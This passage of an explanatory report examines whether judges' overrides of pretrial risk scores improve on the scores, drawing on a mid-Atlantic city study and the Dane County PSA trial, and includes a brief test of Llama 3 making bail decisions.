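| Tool recommended release | 3,784 | 28,208 | 31,992 |
| Tool recommended detention | 2,721 | 3,142 | 5,863 |
| Total | 6,505 | 31,350 | 37,855 |

Judges were harsher than the tool in 12% of the cases where it recommended release, and more lenient in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention. They agreed with it in 82% of cases overall, compared with the 73% expected if they had released the same number of people at random. They also seem to have relied on the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

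"Released" here means that the person got out before the case ended, including by paying money bail. Of the 3,142 people who got out despite a recommendation of detention, judges had set money bail for 82%. Some of these judges may have expected the person to stay in jail, so not every lenient override was necessarily a decision to release.

### Comparing a judge with the score

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with a hypothetical court that releases the same share of defendants but chooses them only by score, lowest first, so that the judge's strictness doesn't affect the comparison. If fewer of the judge's released defendants miss court or get arrested than the hypothetical court's, her overrides have improved on the score.

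For a judge who released 95% of people, the comparison is with releasing the 95% who had the lowest scores. The tool recommended release for about 85%, so that group includes some people it recommended detaining. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if the judge followed every recommendation.

Every judge had the report, so this finding also doesn't show whether judges do better with a tool than without one. They might have done even worse without it.

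The selective labels problem makes it hard to tell how well the score would have done, because outcomes are missing for people with low scores who stayed in jail.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

Angelova and colleagues fill this gap by relying on how the court assigns cases. After an arrest, which judge gets the case depends mostly on who is on shift. Judges who work the same shifts should therefore see similar defendants, so differences in their release rates come from the judges.

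In an invented example, judges A and B each see 1,000 comparable people whom the tool recommends for release. Judge A releases 950, and 95 of those miss court. Judge B releases 800, and 76 of those miss court.

| | People | Missed court | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released by judge B | 800 | 76 | 9.5% |
| Additional people released by judge A | 150 | 19 | 12.7% |
| Released by judge A | 950 | 95 | 10.0% |
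| Everyone, if the trend continues | 1,000 | About 102 | 10.2% |

If judge A releases everyone judge B would, the 150 additional people A releases account for 19 missed court dates, a rate of 12.7%. The people B detained were therefore somewhat riskier than those she released, but most of them would have attended court.

Neither judge released the last 50 people, so the researcher has to extrapolate. The rate of missing court rose from 9.5% to 10% as the share released rose from 80% to 95%. A straight line through those two points reaches about 10.2% at 100%, so about 102 of the 1,000 would miss court if the judge followed every recommendation to release.

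The figure for the 150 people depends on judge A releasing everyone judge B would, which real judges probably don't do. *Deterrence Effects*, a paper on supervised release, points out that assuming all judges rank defendants in the same order rules out differences in skill. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges with similar release rates had very different misconduct rates. A judge near the top of the range had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than a judge near the bottom, and judges who released more people didn't have higher misconduct rates on average.

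Angelova and colleagues fit a line through the data for all 62 judges and assume that the average trend continues to the point where everyone is released. This method doesn't require judges to rank defendants in the same order. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, had already used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct by race.

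The researchers repeated the calculation at nine cutoffs on the tool's detailed new-arrest score. They counted misconduct as missing a required court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ended. They estimate a misconduct rate of 11.5% if the court released the 69% of people with the lowest scores, 13.8% if it released everyone the tool recommended for release, and 14.7% if it released everyone.

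The 14.7% is also the misconduct rate a court would expect if it released people at random, however many it released, because they would be a cross-section of all defendants. If a judge releases 80% of people, choosing them by score would give a rate of 13.0%. A rate of 14% would mean she did better than chance but worse than the score, and a rate of 16% would mean she did worse than chance.

### What the estimates depend on

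The method works only if judges receive comparable defendants. Angelova and colleagues tested whether 21 facts about the case and the defendant could predict how lenient the assigned judge was, after accounting for the shift. Together, the facts did not significantly predict leniency (p = 0.28). The comparison is a little less secure for defendants recommended for detention (p = 0.06).

The result also depends on the line being accurate beyond the judges it is based on. Without extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0%, if every detained person would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have. But some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often extends only a short way past the data. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and then assumed that all or none of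 the remaining people would have committed misconduct, between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the score.

Finally, the method assumes that judges are trying to prevent the misconduct it counts.

### How many judges did better than the score

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants a judge released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the score had been used to choose whom to release at the same release rate. The standard error is 0.5 points, so the true gap is probably between 1.4 and 3.4 points. Angelova and colleagues calculate that releasing people by score would have prevented about 300 offences a year without jailing more people.

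They estimate that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the score and 10%, or about six judges, did better. The standard error is six points, so the share who did worse could be anywhere from about 78% to 100%, and the number who did better could be anywhere from none to about 13.

In the raw results, 76% of judges did worse than the score. But the average judge had only about 600 cases, so luck could easily move her rate by a point or two. Correcting for luck raises the share to 90% if judges' true performance is assumed to follow a bell curve, and to 92% without that assumption. The corrected figures are estimates for the whole group rather than counts of individual judges.

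Judges' performance persisted over time, which luck alone wouldn't explain. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who were one point further above the score's misconduct rate in the earlier half were about 0.7 points further above it in the later half (standard error 0.27). But a court couldn't use these data to decide which judges to trust with overrides, because the estimates for individual judges are too uncertain.

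The totals give a simpler reason to believe that overrides did harm on average. Among people released despite a recommendation of detention, about 29% had misconduct. For overrides not to increase misconduct at a fixed number of releases, the people judges jailed against the tool's advice would have to be at least that risky. If an estimated 13.8% of everyone recommended for release would have had misconduct, and about 14.4% of those in this group whom judges released did, the rate among the 3,784 who stayed in jail would have been roughly 9%. Even at the top of the margin of error it is about 23%, so releasing some of them in place of some of the people the tool recommended detaining would have reduced misconduct.

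Still, seven in ten of the people judges released against the tool's advice had no recorded misconduct, so not every override was necessarily a mistake. A court that cares more about avoiding needless detention than about missed court dates and new arrests might approve of these releases, but it would then have reason to release many of the 3,784 as well.

### Whether overrides were worse than chance

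Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery would have. This is the study's least certain result. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The estimate also changes much more than the comparison with the score does when the researchers vary the method, outcome or cases.

| Version of the test | Judges worse than the score | Judges worse than a lottery |
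| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants with a felony charge | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants without a felony charge | 81% | 80% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
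| Defendants aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |

In every version, at least three-quarters of judges did worse than the score, with standard errors of six or seven percentage points. The share who did worse than a lottery ranges from 14% to 92%, with standard errors of 11 to 16 points. In felony cases, where a wrong decision is likely to matter most, the large majority of judges did better than a lottery.

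The estimate behind the lottery comparison also implies that judges detained people who were much safer than the ones they released, despite having the scores in front of them. Among people whom judges released, 15.9% had misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, then only about 9% of the 6,505 people who stayed in jail would have had misconduct. That is odd, because 42% of them had the tool's highest new-arrest score.

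Money bail could produce some of this pattern, since it keeps people in jail because they are poor rather than dangerous. But the line may also end too low. The flexible curve puts the rate for everyone at 13.5%, which would mean that only about 2% of the detained people would have missed court or been arrested if released. That is very hard to believe, so this version of the test, which makes judges look worst, deserves the least weight. If the true rate for everyone were about 16%, only slightly more than one standard error above the main estimate, the people in jail would be about as risky as those released, and far fewer judges would fall below chance.

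Angelova and colleagues suggest that the court could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate than it did. Even if that is right, their estimates imply that roughly 580 more people would have engaged in misconduct over the period, because thousands more would have been free.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a "high-skill" group of 19 and a "low-skill" group of 43. The high-skill group includes everyone whose chance of being worse than the score was below 90%, so it probably contains some judges who were slightly worse. On average, misconduct rates were 1.5 points below the score's in the high-skill group and 3.5 points above in the low-skill group. Sorting the judges by these same results makes the gap look larger than it is.

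High-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did and at similar scores, and the two groups gave similar weight to the facts it uses. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who wasn't. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree didn't reliably predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with only 62 judges in total, that finding is based on few people.

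Angelova and colleagues then modeled each group's habits, predicting whom its judges would release based on the facts the tool uses. If the judges had always followed those habits, both groups would have done slightly worse than the score. In practice, the high-skill judges did 1.7 points better than they would have by following their habits, and the low-skill judges did nearly three points worse. The researchers conclude that the high-skill judges were making good use of information the tool doesn't have, while the low-skill judges were mostly adding noise.

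Information could plausibly explain the high-skill judges' advantage and the low-skill judges' disadvantage, but the study identified little of that information. When the researchers added details from the pretrial report to the model, such as homelessness, the victim of the alleged violence and the officer's concerns, it explained almost none of the advantage and only about a quarter of a point more of the disadvantage.

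Only three of the 21 facts tested showed a statistically significant difference between the groups, and chance alone would produce about one. Low-skill judges were nine points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges were three points less likely, although the researchers report that such addresses predict little. High-skill judges were more cautious about people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

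Release conditions may also explain why some high-skill judges had better results. At the same score, high-skill judges set money bail about ten percentage points less often. They ordered supervision 13 points more often, drug or alcohol conditions nine points more often, and no contact with the victim seven points more often. Angelova and colleagues see this as a sign that these judges understand defendants' needs. But if treatment or supervision makes people behave better, some of these judges may have been no better at choosing whom to release, and their better results may have come from the conditions they set. The method treats each person's behaviour on release as fixed, so it can't separate better choices from better conditions.

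The judges' reactions to shocking cases, which Esthappan also cites, are clearer evidence of noise. The judges released unrelated defendants 5.4 percentage points less often in the four shifts after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift. The release rate dropped by ten percentage points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants.

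The judge who heard the case usually wasn't the one who had released the person. The quick return to normal suggests that judges hadn't learned anything lasting about risk. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and didn't fall among high-skill judges, but the difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about how they decide whether to set money bail. High-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to race and sex. Because the survey covers few judges and relies on their own accounts, it can suggest what good overrides might use, but it isn't evidence that a court could improve decisions by teaching judges to weigh these factors the same way.

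### Whether the judges had other aims

Other lawful aims are less likely to explain departures here than in many courts, because the city's judges may consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct and have explicit instructions not to pursue other goals.

When the researchers counted only new violent arrests, 94% of judges did worse than the score, and 91% did worse when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its estimated cost to society. These measures matter because judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who is trying to prevent violence, for example, may accept a few more missed court dates.

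Judges also weren't generally giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. For about two-thirds of them, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk was larger than the score would have produced. Judges with smaller gaps tended to be more accurate.

These checks can't cover harms that never lead to an arrest, such as frightening a witness into silence. Officers noted a threat to the community in nearly 8% of cases. To explain why most judges did worse than the score, detentions that prevented such harms would have to be common and concentrated among people with low scores.

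### Prediction mistakes by New York judges

Research in New York City supports the idea that judges misjudge risk, although it doesn't test their overrides. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe missed court dates as inherently difficult to predict, even for experienced judges.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated what would happen if a machine-learning model, rather than judges, ranked defendants. The model combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did racial disparities.

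Angelova and colleagues built the same kind of model for the mid-Atlantic city. It reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points compared with the simple points-based tool, and 95% of judges did worse than the model. Sophisticated modelling therefore can't explain most of the gap between judges and the tool. A simple score seems to help mainly because it treats the same facts the same way every time.

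In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) develops a statistical test for systematic mistakes, meaning decisions that a judge couldn't have made if she had read the available information correctly. In an earlier draft, Rambachan (2022) explains that such mistakes are hard to find because researchers don't know what judges want or know.

Strictness alone can't explain some decisions, though. For example, a judge might release older defendants, 30% of whom miss court, and detain younger defendants, at most 20% of whom would have missed it. If she cares equally about missed dates in both groups, no single standard explains both decisions, so she must be misjudging the risk of at least one group.

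Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about misconduct risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is consistent with the 90% that Angelova and colleagues report for the mid-Atlantic city. Rambachan's figure is a minimum and counts only judges whose decisions fail his test for systematic mistakes, while theirs counts any judge whose results are worse than a particular score's. A judge could pass Rambachan's test and still rank defendants less accurately than the score.

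Neither New York study shows whether overrides help, because the judges never saw the researchers' models and so couldn't override them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish studies that compare a judge with an algorithm from studies of a judge who receives an algorithm's advice. A judge who predicts poorly alone might still override well if she departs from the advice only when she knows something unusual, and even a good predictor might override badly if she departs from it mainly after a frightening case.

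### One city and one tool

The mid-Atlantic study tests the overrides themselves, but in a setting where judges had little chance to add information. They had usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that listed everything the tool used. They rarely questioned the defendant, and the lawyers contributed almost nothing. A judge who hears that a defendant has just started a job, or that a relative will drive him to court, is more likely to have information that the score leaves out.

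The city had also developed the tool on its own defendants and updated it several times, advantages that other tools may lack. A tool developed elsewhere, or an outdated one, might leave more errors for judges to correct. In Dane County, where a prosecutor and a public defender argue each case and the score came from a national tool, the comparison was less favourable to the score.

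## Whether Dane County's judges or the score made fewer errors

The human decision-maker looks better in the Dane County trial than in the mid-Atlantic study. Ben-Michael and colleagues (final version September 2025) compared decisions by the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the PSA printout, and the PSA alone. They found that the printout did not significantly reduce the commissioner's errors. Following every PSA recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner ordered.

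### What counted as an error

The analysis uses the same 1,891 cases as Dane County's agreement rates and counts each decision as either a signature bond or cash bail. The published version covers new arrests, which occurred in 25% of cases. An October 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues also covers missed court dates (18%) and new arrests for violence (5%). In an earlier version of the trial data, about 29% of defendants missed court, so the two analyses may have counted missed dates differently.

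A defendant is "safe" here if he would have no new arrest after release on a signature bond. The two possible errors are needless cash bail for a safe defendant and a mistaken signature bond for an unsafe one. The error rate is the share of all cases with either error, and it weights them equally. It also doesn't account for the size of the bail. A safe defendant given cash bail counts as one error whether he pays $200 and goes home the same afternoon or spends months in jail because he can't pay $5,000.

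### Why random disclosure reveals the change in errors

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail were safe, so nobody can calculate the commissioner's error rate. The trial can still show how much the printout changed that rate. Because of random assignment, the two groups contain the same share of safe people, apart from chance. So if more of the safe people get signature bonds in one group than in the other, fewer of them get cash bail.

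The table shows this with invented numbers for two groups of 1,000.

| Invented figures | Printout withheld | Printout shown | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 570 | +10 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 190 | 170 | −20 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |
| Needless cash bail, if 700 people are safe | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Needless cash bail, if 750 people are safe | 190 | 180 | −10 |

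The first three rows come from court records. The last two depend on the total number of safe people, which nobody observes, but the change is the same in both. The printout prevented 10 needless cash bails and 20 mistaken signature bonds, so the error rate fell by three percentage points. The records can't show whether it fell from 33% to 30% or from 38% to 35%.

The argument works only if the printout affects defendants' behaviour solely through the choice of bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the trial's design guarantees this, but that is doubtful in Dane County, where the pretrial office often used the printout to decide how closely to supervise someone. If closer supervision kept ten people in the printout group from a new arrest, similar people in the other group would still be arrested. The distortion is probably small, but it could matter because the effect the trial was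 trying to measure is also small.

### Errors with and without the printout

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the error rate between cases with and without the printout. The rates of needless cash bail and mistaken signature bonds didn't differ significantly either. The same was true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately.

The number of cases implies a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way for the error rate, and four or five points for each kind of error, though the paper describes its estimates as relatively precise. Adjusting for defendants' records, as the paper does, would probably narrow these margins only a little.

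The printout raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. Even if every additional match had corrected a wrong decision, the fall in errors would have been smaller than the margin of error. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large improvement or a very large harm, but it can't show whether the printout improved the few decisions it changed.

The October 2024 draft also analyzes departures separately. The commissioner departed from the PSA's recommendations less often when he had the printout. He might have used the printout to avoid bad departures while keeping good ones, which would have made his remaining departures right more often.

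Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence of this for either kind of recommendation. Each group had only about 340 recommendations for cash bail, so the margin of error among those cases was roughly ten points, and they could have missed a fairly large improvement. The test also covers only the change that the printout made, not whether the commissioner's departures were good or bad to begin with. Comparing him with the PSA alone gives better evidence on that.

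### Following every recommendation

The trial had no group in which the PSA alone made the decisions, but staff calculated a PSA recommendation for everyone. In the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner's decision matched the recommendation 659 times. He and the PSA would make the same errors in those 659 cases, so any difference between their error counts must come from the other 284.

In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner ordered a signature bond. Court records show which of these people were arrested again. In the remaining 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner ordered cash bail. Nobody observed how those 89 people would have behaved on a signature bond, so a researcher can calculate only the best and worst cases for the PSA.

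Suppose that 60 of the 195 had a new arrest. The 60 is invented, but the 195 and the 89 are real counts. Following the PSA would have avoided 60 mistaken signature bonds but led to 135 needless cash bails. The table adds three possibilities for the 89 and shows how many more errors the PSA would have made than the commissioner, with a minus sign meaning fewer.

| Of the 89, would have had a new arrest | Needless cash bail | Mistaken signature bonds | All errors |
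| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +46 | −60 | −14 |
| 25 | +71 | −35 | +36 |
| All 89 | +135 | +29 | +164 |

Following the PSA alone leads to more needless cash bail in every row, but it may lead to more or fewer mistaken signature bonds. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Needless cash bail was substantially and significantly more common under the PSA alone, and the difference in mistaken signature bonds was generally not significant.

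Comparing the PSA with the commissioner who had the printout gave similar results. His decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations only when he overrode them, so his overrides, most of them lenient, reduced needless cash bail overall.

The researchers also use the cases with a printout to narrow the range. The commissioner followed more of the recommendations for signature bonds in those cases, so the records cover some people like the 89. If these records contain proportionally more arrests than those without a printout, at least a few of the 89 must have been unsafe. The range is useful mainly because the commissioner was rarely harsher than recommended.

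The PSA alone did worst for non-white defendants, who made up 47% of the cases. For them, its total error rate for new arrests was also significantly higher than the commissioner's. The results for white defendants and for women were unclear. If the county had replaced the commissioner with the PSA, non-white defendants would have faced much of the additional needless cash bail.

### How the ranking depends on costs

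Whether the PSA alone is worse overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken signature bond. In the top row of the table, the PSA makes 46 more errors of the first kind and 60 fewer of the second. The commissioner is certain to do better overall only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.3 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond (60 ÷ 46).

Ben-Michael and colleagues did this calculation with the real arrests and accounted for statistical uncertainty. The last column below applies the rule from McLaughlin and Spiess's model to Ben-Michael and colleagues' thresholds. It shows the probability of misconduct above which a judge who weighed the two errors in that ratio would order cash bail.

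| Outcome | Commissioner is better if a needless cash bail is at least this many times as bad | Such a judge orders cash bail above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest | 1.78 | 64% |
| Missed court | 1.63 | 62% |
| New violent arrest | 0.35 | 26% |

Below these thresholds, the data don't clearly favour either the commissioner or the PSA. They never favour the PSA, even if a mistaken signature bond is 100 times as bad as a needless cash bail, because the 89 people might include many whom the PSA would have wrongly given signature bonds.

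The thresholds for new arrests and missed court dates are high. A judge who weighed errors that way would give a signature bond to someone with a 60% chance of a new arrest, and few judges are likely to be so lenient. A judge who thought a mistaken signature bond was four times as bad as a needless cash bail would have a ratio of 0.25, below all three thresholds, so she could not tell from the study whether the commissioner or the PSA did better.

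The paper's summary says that replacing the judge with the score "yields worse classification performance." That is too strong for new arrests, where the score's total error rate was significantly higher only for some groups, such as non-white defendants. The introduction to the 2024 draft also reports significantly more errors for missed court dates, but a threshold of 1.63 means the evidence was unclear when both types of error counted equally.

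For new violent arrests, the commissioner did better than the score when both kinds of error were weighted equally. But these arrests were so rare that almost any cash bail counts as needless by that measure, so a stricter system will nearly always look worse than a more lenient one.

The data were also incomplete. The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those in the trial, and *aihuman package* (Shin, Jiang and Imai, 2025), the documentation for the public data, says they had only half of the planned follow-up. It uses the data to illustrate methods, "not to draw substantive conclusions." The published paper likewise calls its results an illustration rather than the trial's final analysis.

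A shorter follow-up misses some later arrests, so cash bail looks unnecessary more often than it was. This counts against the PSA more than the commissioner because the PSA recommended cash more often. The effect on new arrests is probably modest, since the rate was 27% to 28% over the whole trial, compared with 25% in these data.

### Which defendants the printout might help with

Even if the printout made no difference on average, it might improve decisions about some defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule on when to show the printout, first among rules under which a higher score can only make showing it more likely. For new arrests, the best such rule shows the printout only for people who have the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and a new arrest. They estimate this rule would reduce the error rate by one percentage point compared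 with never showing the printout.

An opposite rule, under which the court shows the printout more readily as scores fall, does almost as well, with an estimated reduction of 0.9 points. For missed court dates, its estimated reduction is much larger, at 3.2 points compared with 0.1. These estimates are probably too high as well, because the researchers chose each rule using the same cases on which they measured its benefit. They don't show that the printout is useful only for high-risk defendants.

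They also looked for cases in which the commissioner should follow the PSA. The best rule again covered only defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores. It guaranteed only a 0.4-point reduction in errors, because they required the rule to help even under the worst assumption about people whose behaviour nobody observed.

### A test of Llama 3

The same method can evaluate any other way of making decisions, as long as researchers can work out the decision it would have produced in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County and gave it 12 facts about each defendant that the PSA uses. They asked it to choose between release and cash bail and to explain its choice.

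Llama 3 would have ordered substantially more needless cash bail than the commissioner, overall and in every group examined. As with the PSA, the difference in mistaken signature bonds was generally not significant.

The model's instructions were to order cash bail if the risks were "too high", but they didn't define "too high". Its harshness might therefore reflect how it interpreted that phrase rather than how well it could tell defendants apart. Unlike the commissioner, it also had no police affidavit or arguments from lawyers. The result applies to Llama 3 with this prompt, and doesn't show how a later model or different instructions would do.

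### Why the mid-Atlantic study reached a different result

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence comparing algorithms with human judges as mixed, and the evidence on when overrides improve decisions as limited. The studies of Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city measure different things, though their findings seem to contradict each other.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
| --- | --- | --- |
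| Tool | The PSA, a national tool, with a local table | The city's own tool |
| Decision | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or jail before the case ended |
| Comparison | Follow every recommendation | Release the lowest scores, at the judge's own release rate |
| Error | Needless cash bail or a mistaken signature bond | Misconduct among the people released |
| Outcome in the main analysis | New arrest | New arrest or missed court |
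| Information | A hearing with a prosecutor and a public defender | Usually a written report read before the hearing |
| Decision-makers | One commissioner in most cases | 62 judges |

The most likely explanation is that the PSA had a stricter cutoff. In the Dane County cases without a printout, it recommended cash bail in 36%, while the commissioner ordered it in 25%. A stricter system will usually order more needless cash bail, however well it distinguishes between defendants. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with the score set to release the same share of defendants as she did.

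An invented example shows how the same decision-maker could produce both results. A tool rates 640 of 1,000 defendants as low risk and 360 as high risk. On a signature bond, 20% of the low-risk group and 40% of the high-risk group would have a new arrest. The tool recommends cash bail for all 360 high-risk defendants. A commissioner with no ability to judge risk orders cash bail for 250 people at random.

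| Who gets cash bail | Needless cash bail | Mistaken signature bonds | New arrests among people with signature bonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 360 high-risk people | 216 | 128 | 20% |
| 250 people at random | 182 | 204 | 27% |
| 250 of the high-risk people | 150 | 172 | 23% |

The random commissioner orders 34 fewer needless cash bails than the tool recommends. He does better than the tool overall if a needless cash bail is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. But if the score is used to select the same number of people for cash bail as he does, it makes fewer errors of both kinds. He also does worse than the score by Angelova and colleagues' measure, with a new-arrest rate of 27% rather than 23%.

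The Dane County commissioner's advantage over the PSA could come from leniency, from skill at choosing who gets cash bail, or from both. Testing his skill would require comparing his decisions with those of a rule that gives cash bail to the 25% of defendants with the highest scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows that comparison, but they report results only for the PSA's recommendations and Llama 3.

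How each study treats cash bail could also contribute. The Dane County study counts cash bail for a safe person as an error even if he pays it and goes home, while the mid-Atlantic study counts him as released. More than half of the Dane County cash bails were for $1,000 or less, so many of the additional cash bails the PSA recommended might not have kept anyone in jail for long. Counting only detentions could therefore make the PSA look better, though the published results don't test this.

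The choice of outcome probably matters less. When Angelova and colleagues counted only new arrests, as the published Dane County analysis does, 89% of judges still did worse than the score.

The commissioner may also have had better information, because he heard from lawyers, or the city's tool may have been better than the PSA. Neither study varied the lawyers or the tool, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

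Finally, one commissioner can't represent judges in general. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about one in ten of the city's judges did better than the score, and Dane County's commissioner may have been like them. The trial in Utah, where judges decided without hearing from lawyers, could help separate these explanations. Comparing those judges with the PSA at equal strictness would show whether judges can improve on it when they have little more than written information.
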